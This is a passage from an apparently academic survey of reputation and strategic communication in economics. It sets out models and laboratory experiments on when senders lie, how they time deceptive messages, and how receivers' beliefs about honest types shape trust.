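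|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 83% or more | 100% |

In the agency's best equilibrium, an opportunist with a very high reputation warns in every period, and the public still follows its advice. With a moderate reputation, it mixes true and false reports and keeps its false warnings below the limit. With a low reputation, it gives false warnings exactly as often as the limit allows. In each case it lies more often than the type it is imitating, so its reputation tends to fall.

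As the agency becomes more patient (δ approaches 1), its rate of false warnings approaches 33% at almost every level of reputation, even where the public would tolerate far more. This is also the sender's best rate in Bayesian persuasion. Mathevet and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the agency lies more as its reputation rises, which held for patient agencies in nearly all of their computations. The limit does not depend on how often the commitment type lies, but the agency's payoff does. An agency that imitates a much more honest type reveals its true type faster and earns less.

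For any fixed level of patience, a type that lies close enough to 33% of the time is a poor one for the agency to imitate. Suppose that an agency with a reputation of 50% gives false warnings in a third of low-risk periods. A correct report of low risk raises its reputation to about 55% if the commitment type gives false warnings in 20% of such periods, but only to about 51% if the commitment type does so in 30%. In the second case, the agency has little reason to admit that the risk is low, and unless its reputation is extremely high, it earns barely more than it would by always telling the truth. With δ at 0.9 or 0.95, the agencies in the paper's computations did better imitating the 20% type than the 30% type at every reputation up to 85%. With δ close to 1, the 30% type was generally better to imitate.

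### When no type is bound to be honest

The results so far depend on a commitment type. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, shows that a sender can benefit from the receiver's uncertainty even if everyone knows that no such type exists. The game is the loan example with a lying cost c, repeated with a new receiver each time. The sender's type is c, which the receivers do not know, though they see whether each past recommendation was right.

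Suppose first that every possible cost is below 1, the gain from an acceptance, so that any sender would lie about a bad case if it expected the receiver to believe it. If receivers knew a sender's cost, its average payoff could not exceed p, the share of good cases, however patient it was. When they don't know it, the highest average payoff for a very patient sender is

p × (1 + (C − c) ÷ (2p + C × (1 − 2p)))

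where C is the highest cost to which receivers give any positive probability. The next table applies this formula to a sender who can lie for free (c = 0) when 30% of cases are good.

| Highest cost that receivers think possible | Free liar's highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 (cost known) | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Just below 1 | 0.60 |

The last figure equals the prosecutor's 60 convictions per 100 defendants. The formula does not include the probabilities of the types. A very patient sender cares little about how long it takes to build a reputation, so it prefers to imitate the most trustworthy type that receivers consider possible, however unlikely they think that type is.

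To benefit from such a reputation, the sender has to alternate between building it and exploiting it. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, receivers start by trusting every recommendation. The sender sometimes raises its reputation by admitting that a case is bad, and sometimes lowers it by lying. This phase eventually ends, and from then on receivers believe the sender only in periods when it tells the truth. They may never learn its type. The sender's reputation need not fade as it would under noisy observation, because receivers can tell exactly which recommendations were false.

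More honest types do not always help liars. Suppose receivers also think that the sender might have a cost above 1 and so prefer honesty even when they trust it. If senders can only make recommendations and cannot say anything else about themselves, Pei proves that those with costs below 1 can reach their full persuasion payoff only if

C × (c* − 1) ≤ 2

where c* is the lowest of the costs that are at least 1. If the only such cost is 1.5, the left side is 0.75 and liars can reach that payoff. If receivers also give a tiny probability to a cost of 5, the left side rises to 2.5 and they no longer can.

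This happens because liars can reach their full persuasion payoff only if a more honest type also lies now and then, so that a lie does not give them away. A sender with a cost of 1.5 will do this only if complete honesty is unattractive in equilibrium. If receivers think a sender with a cost of 5 is possible, the sender with a cost of 1.5 can do well by imitating it, so it is less willing to lie. Adding a very honest type to the receiver's prior can therefore reduce an opportunist's ability to mislead, whereas adding a moderately honest one can increase it.

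### A slightly wrong picture of the commitment type

An agent can imitate a type only if the receiver knows what that type's record would look like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, asks what happens if the receiver is slightly mistaken about that record. In the noisy product-choice game, high effort produces a good signal two thirds of the time. Suppose customers think a truly committed firm would get good signals 70% of the time, perhaps because they imagine it has exceptional quality control, but are right about the signals an opportunist's effort produces.

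Vong proves that this small error can remove the reputation effect entirely. With p and q as the probabilities of a good signal after high and low effort, a very patient opportunist's payoff is at most the larger of 1 and

2 − (1 − p) ÷ (p − q)

which is the most it could get if customers knew its type. In the example this is 1, compared with almost 2 when customers have the right figure. The loss is smaller when signals are more accurate. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the limit is 1.83.

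The opportunist fails because no amount of effort can produce good signals 70% of the time. Its record will always fit a hard-working opportunist better than a committed firm. If customers expect an opportunist to work hard and it does, each signal lowers the odds that the firm is committed by about 0.26% on average, so the odds halve roughly every 270 periods. This is slow, but a firm patient enough to benefit from a reputation also cares about what happens after the reputation is gone.

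An error of the same size does much less damage if the firm can still produce the record that customers expect. If the commitment type works hard only 60% of the time, it gets good signals 53% of the time. If customers believe the figure is 56%, a firm can match that by working hard a little more often, and it then builds a reputation for doing that instead. The damage depends on whether some mixture of high and low effort would produce the expected signals. When signals can also be inconclusive, and are equally likely to be so after either effort, no mixture can produce the record expected by customers who think a committed firm will have even slightly fewer inconclusive signals.

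Vong's customers make a version of the zero-prior mistake. They give the commitment type a positive probability but give no probability to the signals it would really produce, so their beliefs lack the grain of truth that Gossner's argument depends on. If they considered a range of rates that included two thirds, a patient firm could build a reputation again. Customers would also gain, because a customer facing a firm that slacks gets 1 from the standardized product, while one with good reason to buy the customized product expects at least 1.5.

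## How suspicion can make honest agents less informative

In most of the models so far, honest senders always tell the truth, so suspicion may cause the receiver to ignore their messages but does not change what they say. Many real advisers share the receiver's goals but still choose their words carefully, because they want the receiver to listen to them next time. They may hold back the truth when it is what a biased adviser would say. A lower prior on honesty can then reduce both the information that well-meaning senders give and the use that receivers make of it.

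### Advice that sounds biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Saying so would make a policymaker more likely to think the scientist is racist and to discount the scientist's advice on other issues. A scientist who cares enough about those issues will recommend affirmative action instead. But the policymaker can foresee this and so learns nothing from the recommendation.

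Morris's example of a financial adviser is easier to put into numbers. In each of two rounds, an asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser has private information that is right 75% of the time. The investor chooses what share of their money to invest. Their loss is the squared difference between that share and the ideal share, which is 1 if the asset does well and 0 if it does badly. Before the outcome is known, the investor therefore does best to invest a share equal to the probability that the asset will do well. An *aligned* adviser has the same payoffs as the investor, and so gains nothing from a bad investment. A *biased* adviser has surplus stock to sell and always wants the investor to buy more. Both are opportunists, because neither is bound to tell the truth.

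In the second round, neither type of adviser has any reason to protect its reputation. The aligned adviser reports truthfully, and the biased one always says "buy". After "avoid", the investor puts in 25%. After "buy", the investor puts in 75% if certain that the adviser is aligned, but only 58% if the adviser is equally likely to be aligned or biased. An aligned adviser with good news wants the investor to put in 75%, so it wants to enter the second round with a good reputation.

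Now suppose that the aligned adviser also tells the truth in the first round, and that the biased adviser cares equally about both rounds. The biased adviser then always says "buy" in the first round too, so an adviser who says "avoid" must be aligned. Saying "buy" lowers the adviser's reputation even if the asset does well. If the investor initially thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be aligned, that probability falls to 43% after a "buy" that turns out right and to 20% after one that turns out wrong.

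An aligned adviser with good news therefore has to choose between two benefits:

- Saying "buy" raises the investment from 25% to 58%, which reduces the investor's expected loss in this round by 0.222.
- Saying "avoid" raises the adviser's reputation to 100%, which reduces the expected loss in the next round by 0.0186.

The adviser will lie if the second decision is more than about 12 times as important as the first. Morris's formulas give the equivalent figure for other priors.

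| Prior that the adviser is aligned | After a "buy" that proves right | After a "buy" that proves wrong | Importance of the second decision above which an aligned adviser stops always telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 6% | 7 times the first |
| 50% | 43% | 20% | 12 times |
| 80% | 75% | 50% | 34 times |
| 95% | 93% | 83% | 240 times |

An adviser under suspicion has more to gain from saying "avoid" than a trusted adviser, whose reputation would suffer little from a single "buy". The suspected adviser also has less to lose by saying "avoid", because the investor would only half believe a "buy" anyway.

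### When no information gets through

This kind of lying reinforces itself. If the investor expects aligned advisers to say "avoid" even when they have good news, then "avoid" is weaker evidence of bad news and the investor reacts less to it. A false "avoid" therefore does less harm to the current decision, which makes it more tempting. Meanwhile, "buy" becomes even stronger evidence that the adviser is biased. Eventually even a biased adviser has no reason to say "buy", because it hurts the adviser's reputation and hardly changes the investment.

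Morris proves that if the aligned adviser cares enough about the second decision relative to the first, the only first-round equilibria are babbling ones, in which the investor learns nothing about either the asset or the adviser. In a standard signalling game, good types find it easier to stand out from bad types the more they want to. Here, wanting it more makes it harder, because what the adviser loses by sending a signal depends on how much the investor believes it.

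The damage is limited because the result guarantees uninformative advice only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones. But a longer relationship does not reliably solve the problem. In Morris's infinitely repeated version, aligned advisers do not always tell the truth even if they are extremely patient.

### The mechanic who will not replace an engine

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of a relationship. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, who each come once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist u and the wrong one gives the motorist −w, where w is larger than u. A motorist who stays away gets 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one always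 replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers got, but not which ones they needed.

Suppose that u = 1, w = 2, and motorists initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If good mechanics always made the right repair, a visit would be worth 1 with a good mechanic and −0.5 with a bad one, so motorists would come until the probability of a bad mechanic passed two thirds. A single tune-up would prove that the mechanic is good, and each engine replacement before that would double the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists would stop coming after eight replacements in a row, but a good mechanic's first eight cars all need new engines only one time in 256.

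Yet this small risk is enough to ruin the business. Wolitzky (2024) explains why in *Reputation in Markets*, starting from the mechanic's last chance.

1. Suppose the mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car also needs one. Replacing it earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. An unnecessary tune-up costs 2 now but proves that the mechanic is good, and so earns 1 from every later customer. The tune-up is better if the discount factor δ is above (u + w) ÷ (2u + w), which is 0.75 here.
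2. The eighth motorist expects a good mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That would be wrong half the time, so a visit is worth −0.5 with either type of mechanic, and the motorist stays away.
3. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same choice after six. The seventh motorist also stays away, and the argument continues back to the first.

This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, some motorists may come, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

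Trust breaks down here because the mechanic is patient. A mechanic with δ below 0.75 would replace the eighth engine and accept the loss of business, so motorists could trust the mechanic until then. In the product-choice game, by contrast, patience allowed a firm to profit from its reputation. If the mechanic is patient, the size of the prior hardly matters. If the chance of a bad mechanic were 1 in 10,000, it would take 15 replacements instead of eight to drive customers away, but the argument would still extend back to the first one.

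The motorists' option to stay away is just as important. If they had to come, a good mechanic would lose nothing by replacing an engine, and could restore their reputation by doing a tune-up on the next car that needed one. A mechanic without customers can't do that. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the same problem arises in a wider class of games where receivers can leave and any behaviour good enough to keep them sometimes produces a signal that looks bad. One example is a stockbroker who announces bad times when times are good, to avoid resembling a broker who always announces good times.

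### What produces the harm and what removes it

Both models require a sender who wants to be trusted later and a message or action that points to the bad type. They differ in why the sender's attempt to look good fails. Morris's adviser only talks, so the investor can discount "avoid" when too many advisers say it. The mechanic's unnecessary tune-up would prove good intentions, but the benefit goes to later customers, not to the motorist who pays for it. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A motorist who planned to return might accept one wrong repair to find a good mechanic.

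The direction of the bias also matters. A bad adviser might want the investor to be wrong, like the enemies in Sobel's model, instead of always wanting more investment. No particular message is then evidence of a bad adviser, and Morris finds that there is always an equilibrium in which aligned advisers tell the truth. The same is true if biased advisers are equally likely to favor more or less investment and there are only two messages. With a wider range of messages, advisers would choose more moderate ones to avoid seeming biased in either direction.

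Better evidence can help, but it may have to be very good. If Morris's adviser had perfect information, or could later prove what they had known, the investor could treat any false report as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. In the mechanic's case, Ely and colleagues let later motorists see whether each repaired car worked, but the problem remained as long as this information was sometimes wrong.

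Another possible solution is to add mechanics who are committed to making the right repair. In the example with u = 1 and w = 2, motorists would always come if they thought the chance of such a mechanic was above one third. But if committed honest and bad mechanics are both rare, the honest ones have to be far more common than the bad ones to make a difference. A more direct solution is for the mechanic to pay customers openly. Payments too small to make a visit worthwhile even with a poor repair have no effect, but a large enough payment lets a good mechanic stand out from a bad one, who never pays.

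Forgetting can help too. In Sperisen's (2015) *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, if motorists see only a few of the mechanic's recent visits, there is an equilibrium in which the mechanic makes the right repair every time. A longer but still limited record brings the problem back for a patient mechanic, because motorists who can't see the earlier repairs can still see whether other people stayed away afterwards. When news spreads by word of mouth and fades with time, a patient mechanic makes the right repair as long as an average of no more than 0.5 future customers learn about each visit, and some motorists still hear enough to avoid a bad mechanic.

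The problem persists in later theory. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* studies an expert who wants a client to keep trying their services, although only a skilled expert can produce anything of value. It finds that the expert's concern for reputation can be too strong unless the two coordinate on extremely inefficient behaviour.

People may be less willing to harm others to protect their reputations than the models assume. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a long-run player's reputation could help or harm that player, depending on the game. Reputation seldom did harm, because subjects' concern for others outweighed their concern for reputation when the two conflicted. Morris's result would also be weaker if the adviser liked telling the truth for its own sake, because the adviser would then have a reason to be honest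 whatever the investor believed.

Suspicion can distort advice even when the expert has no future reputation to protect. In Chung and Harbaugh's recommendation game, an unbiased expert whom the decision-maker suspects of bias recommends the action that goes against the suspected bias to be more persuasive, and biased experts lie more than they would if their bias were known. Subjects in their experiment largely behaved as predicted.

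### Fewer successful lies, less honest information

Morris distinguishes three effects of letting the receiver learn about the adviser from the first round. Biased advisers may behave better to protect their reputations, and the receiver may enter the second round knowing whom to trust. These are gains, but aligned advisers may also withhold the truth.

In the investor example, access to the adviser's record can help or hurt the investor, depending on how much the second decision matters. With a 50% prior, an investor who ignores all advice loses 0.25 per decision on average. If a different investor made the second decision without knowing the adviser's record, the adviser would have no reputation to protect, and listening would reduce the average loss to 0.229. Using the record reduces the second-round loss to 0.225, as long as aligned advisers still tell the truth in the first round. If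 the second decision is 10 times as important as the first, that improvement is worth about 0.044 in units of the first decision. Once the second decision matters so much that first-round advice becomes babbling, the investor loses an extra 0.021 on the first decision and learns nothing useful for the second.

Biased advisers don't become more truthful in this example, because they care equally about both rounds and always say "buy". If they cared ten times as much about the second round, they would sometimes report bad news truthfully in the first, mostly when their reputation was neither very high nor very low. Suspicion would then prevent some lies, and the receiver would have to weigh that benefit against the loss of any information that aligned advisers withheld.

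In the central bank example, mistrust helped the firm because the leader could respond by ordering a more accurate report. The mechanic has no similar response. With a 1% chance of a bad mechanic, u = 1 and w = 2, a first visit would be worth 0.985 to the motorist if good mechanics ignored their reputations, and only one repair in 200 would be wrong. When good mechanics are patient and motorists hire anyone they know to be good, no motorist visits and all of that value is lost.

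## Laboratory games with a known share of honest senders

The motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model know exactly how likely the mechanic is to be bad, and most of the other receivers discussed so far start with a similar figure. Hardly anyone has such a figure outside a laboratory, but an experimenter can fix the share of honest senders, announce it, and compare what receivers do with what they would do if they followed Bayes' rule. Ettinger and Jehiel did this with their twenty-period game, in which a hostile sender has to choose when to tell its first lie.

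### Eight people and two machines

The 417 subjects, mostly undergraduates at a Paris university, took part in 23 sessions between 2007 and 2019. In each of the ten baseline sessions, ten receivers faced eight human senders and two computers that always told the truth. Human senders had the hostile sender's payoffs. The fifth period of the game counted five times as much as any other. Subjects played the whole game five times, with new random pairings each time.

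Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine and that human senders lied in half of their messages on average. They did not know what human senders stood to gain. The software enforced the average by assigning each human sender 9, 10 or 11 lies to tell over the twenty periods, and the sender chose when to tell them. Even subjects who disliked lying had to lie, so the experiment measured only the timing of lies.

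Human senders used the deceptive tactic (four truths, then a lie in the fifth period) 28% of the time, twice the equilibrium rate of 14%. Senders who used it earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who first lied earlier. In equilibrium, both groups would earn about 238, and a receiver who ignored every message would limit a hostile sender to 225.

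The 28% is also above the 25% limit that applies when receivers understand what senders are doing. Out of every 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people using the deceptive tactic. So after four true messages, the fifth was slightly more likely to be false than true, and receivers should have given it no weight. On average, they chose a number about 0.29 away from the message, as if the chance of a lie were 29%.

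The average includes two different groups. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, a trusting group of 57% kept moving closer to the sender's messages, or at least no further away, through the fifth period. Another 24% did the same for four periods and then turned cautious in the fifth. The cautious group earned an expected 695 points over the five periods, and the trusting group earned 615. In the 2016 version of their paper, Ettinger and Jehiel point out that a receiver could have ignored the messages, always chosen 1/2, and been certain of 675 points, which is more than the trusting group's expected score.

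Receivers made the mistake that lowered their payoffs only in the fifth period, and they were not gullible in general. Once they had seen a lie, they stayed an average of 0.475 away from later messages, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.5. If anything, they were too suspicious of senders with long clean records. Even after 15 or 18 true messages, the average distance never fell below 0.06, although in equilibrium every sender who tells the truth in the fifth period is a machine.

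### Changing the prior and the stakes

The other 13 sessions each changed one feature of the game. The "cautious" column gives the share of receivers who turned cautious in the fifth period, among those who had seen no lie before then.

| Sessions | Deceptive tactic, observed | Deceptive tactic, in equilibrium | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (10 sessions) | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| 10% machines instead of 20% (3) | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
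| Fifth period counts ten times as much (3) | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Receivers know what human senders gain (4) | 19% | 14% | 25% |
| Game ends after the fifth period (3) | 5% | 14% | 18% |

Cutting the share of honest senders from 20% to 10% should have reduced the use of the deceptive tactic by almost half, since receivers would have less reason to trust a clean record, but its use hardly changed. The tactic's frequency was 25%, more than twice the 11% limit that applies when 10% of senders are honest. In theory, the receiver's prior restrains hostile senders here, but these senders behaved as if it did not matter. However, there were only three sessions, and receivers start out suspicious at either share.

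Fewer senders waited when the stakes were higher, although higher stakes should have made waiting more attractive. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the fifth period stood out more when it carried more weight, so more receivers became wary of it and senders anticipated this. Waiting was still very profitable. According to the 2016 version, it earned 675 points in these sessions, against 403 for lying earlier.

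Telling receivers what human senders stood to gain made a difference only after receivers had gained experience. The deceptive tactic earned 375 points in the first play and 386 in the second, while other timings earned 298 and 257. From the third play on, the tactic no longer earned significantly more. Receivers seem to have learned mainly from being deceived. In the last two plays, 60% of those who had already met a sender using the tactic turned cautious in the fifth period, compared with 17% of those who had not. In the baseline sessions, where receivers had to guess senders' motives, the figures were 30% and 3%. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 receivers, but the pairings were random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the gap.

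When the game ended after the fifth period, the tactic almost disappeared. The equilibrium for the first five periods is the same whether or not fifteen more follow, so shortening the game should not have had this effect. The observed rate of four truths followed by a lie was 5%, not far from the roughly 3% expected if senders flipped a coin before each message.

### Knowing how often, but not when

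Ettinger and Jehiel explain the main results by how receivers used the average lie rate. A receiver who has heard that human senders lie half the time on average can assume that this rate holds in every period. After four true messages, the receiver would then think the fifth only 10% likely to be false. Ettinger and Jehiel call this reasoning "coarse".

In their model, three quarters of receivers are coarse and one quarter are fully rational. Human senders divide in the same way. Coarse senders don't see that today's message affects tomorrow's trust, so they lie at random, while rational senders always wait for the fifth period. Adding the coarse senders who produce the pattern by chance gives

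1/4 + 3/4 × 1/32 = 27%

which is close to the observed 28%. Rational receivers behave like coarse ones for four periods, so that senders don't notice them, and then ignore the fifth message. The model also predicts that the deceptive tactic will pay, earning 371 points against 235 for earlier lies.

A receiver who overestimated the share of machines would also trust too much, but in a different pattern. Someone who started out 50% sure of facing a machine, and who understood a hostile sender's incentives, would follow the first four messages closely but become more cautious in the fifth period, when a hostile sender with a clean record lies. The 2016 version points out that the equilibrium predicts this jump in caution for any share of honest senders, so a wrong prior over types could not have produced the steady rise in trust that most receivers showed. They instead had wrong beliefs about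 how hostile senders behave.

Four further sessions in the 2016 version tested this more directly by asking receivers in each period how likely it was that they faced a machine. The trusting group raised their estimates by about as much after a true fourth message as after a true fifth. The cautious group's estimates barely changed after a true fourth message but rose sharply after a true fifth. The cautious group evidently understood that only the fifth period distinguished people from machines, so their caution in that period was not just nervousness about a big decision.

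If this account is right, a more accurate figure for the share of honest senders would not have helped most of these receivers.

### How well the account holds up

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter share of rational players to match the 28% of senders who used the tactic, so the fact that the model reproduces that figure is not evidence for it. The receivers' behavior is better evidence, because the same share implies that about 25% of them should turn cautious in the fifth period, and 24% did. The model also explains why the tactic was profitable and why halving the share of machines made no difference.

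Other results fit the model less well. It predicts that 27% of human senders will use the deceptive tactic in the higher-stakes and informed-receiver sessions too, but the observed figure was 19%, closer to the equilibrium predictions of 18% and 14%. Ettinger and Jehiel put more weight on the direction of change, because the equilibrium predicts that higher stakes will make the tactic more common, and it became less common. They acknowledge that neither theory explains the five-period sessions.

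Receivers also revised their beliefs much more slowly than even a coarse thinker should. A coarse receiver's distance from the message should fall from 0.40 in the first period to 0.10 in the fifth, but the actual average fell only from 0.33 to 0.29. The estimated share of coarse receivers depends on the method. In the 2016 version, a statistical model that allows for random errors gives 58% instead of 75%. Adding a third type, who distrusts every message, gives 55% coarse, 30% rational and 15% sceptical.

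The instructions may have encouraged coarse thinking, because they gave the average lie rate but no information about timing. In four sessions described in the 2016 version, senders could lie as often as they liked, and receivers learned the past lie rate only after the first play. Senders lied 46% of the time and used the deceptive tactic 28% of the time, so the quota on lies was not responsible. But receivers still saw the average for most of the experiment. Real observers often, but not always, have such a figure, for instance from an audit that reports an overall error rate.

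### Priors that subjects bring with them

Subjects may not adopt the prior that an experimenter announces. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, found signs of this in one of the first laboratory tests of reputation theory. In their game, a borrower asks for a loan in each of eight periods. Lenders know how the borrower treated earlier loans and want to lend only if the borrower will repay. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but a small, announced share earn more by repaying. In equilibrium, the other borrowers repay at first to pass for this type, then default more and more often as the end approaches.

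After many repetitions, subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt showed that this would be rational if lenders believed that some borrowers would repay even though defaulting earned them more. They estimated this extra probability at 17% and called it a "homemade" prior because subjects had brought it to the laboratory. A lender told that 10% of borrowers had a reason to repay would then act as if the share were about a quarter, which gives a borrower planning to default more trust to exploit.

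A homemade prior is an attractive explanation, but researchers can also add one after the fact to make a theory fit. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) recount in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* that Camerer and Weigelt guarded against this by running new sessions in which every borrower had a reason to default, and that the equilibrium with a 17% prior predicted behaviour there surprisingly well.

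Later tests gave the theory less support. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, which no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain. The prior they estimated from their own data also differed from 17%. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted several amended versions of the theory to data from both experiments. Some fitted a given experiment well, but the size of the amendment varied between designs. So if subjects do bring a prior about other people's honesty, an experimenter cannot measure it once and use the same number elsewhere.

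Cox and colleagues' own experiment casts doubt on whether uncertainty over types caused such behaviour. Their subjects played a repeated game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other then responds. Both earn 7 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If one cooperates and the other betrays them, the cooperator gets 0 and the betrayer gets 12. After five such games, subjects played five more against new opponents, and the first mover could now see how the second mover had behaved in the earlier games. Second movers had not expected this when they played those games, so a selfish player's record should have revealed their type and ended trust. Instead, cooperation rose slightly, and first movers placed more trust in players with good records but no less in those with bad ones.

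Cox and colleagues propose that players roughly guess how long the other side will keep cooperating and use that guess to decide when to stop, without working out what kind of person they face. In their literature review, they mention chat logs from an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, in which two-person teams tried to predict when their opponents would defect and then defect one period earlier. The logs contained no sign of teams deliberately posing as a different type. Cooperation that starts high and collapses near the end can come from this simpler reasoning as well as from reputation building.

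Receivers may also trust messages when senders have no reputation to build and no honest type to imitate. In *Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005), each sender learned whether they were an "A" or a "B", which were equally likely, and then claimed to be one or the other. An A wanted the receiver to know their type, but a B preferred to hide it. The receiver earned 4 for a correct guess, 1 for a wrong guess and 3 for a safe choice, so they should have guessed "A" only if it was at least two thirds likely. Across 156 plays, 69% of B senders claimed to be A, so the claim was true only 54% of the time. About a third of the receivers who heard it still guessed "A", earning 2.6 on average instead of the safe 3.

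The subjects in that experiment took turns in both roles. In the one session with individual records, 4 of the 13 subjects usually hid their type as senders but tended to believe other senders. They knew from their own conduct why a B would lie, but did not apply that knowledge when they received messages.

### Announcing how far a sender can commit

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can persuade a judge because the prosecutor has to report the result of the chosen investigation. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied how firmly a sender could make such a commitment. The sender first chose a reporting plan, which the receiver saw, then learned the state and could privately revise the plan. The message came from the original plan with an announced probability, and otherwise from the revised one. This probability corresponds to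 credibility in Lipnowski and colleagues' theory. Fréchette and colleagues note that it can also stand for the receiver's prior that the sender is not an opportunist who would exploit the chance to revise.

They combined this with two rules, one letting senders report anything and the other letting them withhold the truth but not misstate it. Commitment should have opposite effects under the two rules. Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a plan is by the correlation between the true state and the action a rational receiver would take. With the prosecutor's figures (a 30% prior and a 50% threshold for conviction), the theory implies the following correlations.

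| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender can report anything | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sender can only withhold | 1 | 0.53 |

A sender who can withhold information but not lie, and who has made no commitment, reveals everything because the receiver takes silence as bad news. Commitment lets that sender keep some bad cases hidden among the good ones.

Subjects responded to commitment in the predicted directions. When senders could report anything, their original plans revealed much more than their revisions, and more commitment made communication more informative. When senders could only withhold information, both patterns reversed. Receivers paid more attention to the original plan when it was more likely to produce the message, so they were using the announced probability.

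However, the effects were not the size the theory predicted. Under full commitment, the two rules should have led to equally informative messages, but senders revealed more when they could only withhold information than when they could report anything. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders chose their public plan as if it did not bind them, so those who could report anything planned to report good news every time. A prosecutor who did this would implicate every defendant. The judge would then acquit them all, making as many mistakes as under the investigation that best serves the prosecutor. Receivers facing real senders may therefore be safer from skilful persuasion than the theory implies, but no better informed.

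### Lies that the outcome cannot expose

In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, receivers caught every lie as soon as the period ended. When some lies are harder to catch than others, a sender can also protect its reputation by choosing those. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied this choice in a game where a project manager holds three cards. Each card has an even chance of showing a star, which stands for a successful project. The manager reports a number of stars to an investor, the investor decides whether to invest, and both then see one card drawn at random.

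The drawn card can expose some lies and not others.

| Claim | Truth | Chance that the card exposes the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars | None | 100% |
| Three stars | One | 67% |
| Three stars | Two | 33% |
| Two stars | One or none | 0% |

A claim of two stars is consistent with any card, so a manager who makes it can always deny having lied. More than 92% of managers lied at least once. When managers met a new investor each period, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. When they stayed with the same investor, such lies became rare, because investors often stopped investing with a manager they had caught. But reputation had no discernible effect on how often managers told deniable lies, and managers who told only deniable lies earned more.

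Investors could detect these managers from the overall pattern of their announcements, but never by looking only for contradictions. A manager who claimed two stars for every weak hand would never announce fewer than two, whereas an honest manager would announce fewer than two half the time. An honest manager would therefore go five periods without a low announcement only once in 32 tries. A manager who exaggerated only occasionally would take far longer to identify. Investors earned much less than they would have with full information, but more than in sessions where managers could not send messages.

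Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing liars*, tested how much checking is necessary to counter hidden lies. A sender recommended one of three options to a receiver, who did not know what each option paid. Afterwards, the receiver learned of any dishonesty with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%, depending on the session. The receiver could then, at no cost, cut the sender's earnings to less than any option would have paid.

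Senders were substantially more honest when detection and punishment were certain than in sessions where receivers learned of lies but could not punish them. Honesty stayed about as high when the chance of detection fell to 50%, and in most of the payoff scenarios it stayed high even at 10%. At 25% it was significantly lower than when detection was certain. A 25% chance of detection would be expected to deter people at least as much as a 10% chance, so that dip may be partly due to chance differences between the people in each session. Behnk and colleagues suggest that senders may overestimate small risks or dread punishment itself.

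The severity and cost of punishment probably mattered more than the rate of detection. Behnk and colleagues review several earlier experiments in which a receiver who punished a liar also gave up all their own earnings. In those experiments, the option to punish did not generally make senders more honest. In Behnk and colleagues' own experiment, receivers accepted recommendations about equally often at every detection rate. The possibility of punishment had changed how receivers expected senders to behave, even though they had learned nothing new about what kind of people the senders were.

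### What an announced prior leaves out

Ettinger and Jehiel fixed the share of honest senders and announced it, so they could rule out that receivers misplaced their trust because they had never heard how rare honest senders were. Field data seldom allow this, because nobody knows what an investor or an intelligence officer believed at the start. Even so, subjects did not always use the announced prior. In the sessions that asked for beliefs, subjects should have given a sender who had told the truth once about a one in three chance of being a machine, but the trusting group put it at nearly 50%.

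The experiments also cover a narrow range of priors. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers initially believed that 80% or 90% of senders were human and would lie about half the time. An observer who has worked with a source for years may instead start out confident that the source is honest. No session had an honest share near 78%, the approximate level at which every hostile sender should wait for the fifth period, so the experiments do not test how much a hostile sender gains when the receiver is confident of its honesty.

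The machines that played the honest senders never made mistakes. In Benabou and Laroque's model, honest senders sometimes do, which lets opportunists pass off their lies as errors. Receivers in the experiments also learned whether each message was false before the next one arrived, whereas real audiences may wait years to find out, or never find out.

Students playing for an average of about €15 had little reason to study the game closely. Professionals with more at stake might see the danger of the fifth period sooner. There is slight evidence for this in the higher-stakes sessions, where 30% of receivers turned cautious, compared with 24% in the others. But the students could fall for the deceptive tactic, lose only a few euros and meet a new sender minutes later, an advantage that professionals may lack. Most of the caution in these experiments came from subjects who had already been deceived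 in this way.

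## Experiments that change beliefs about a source's motives

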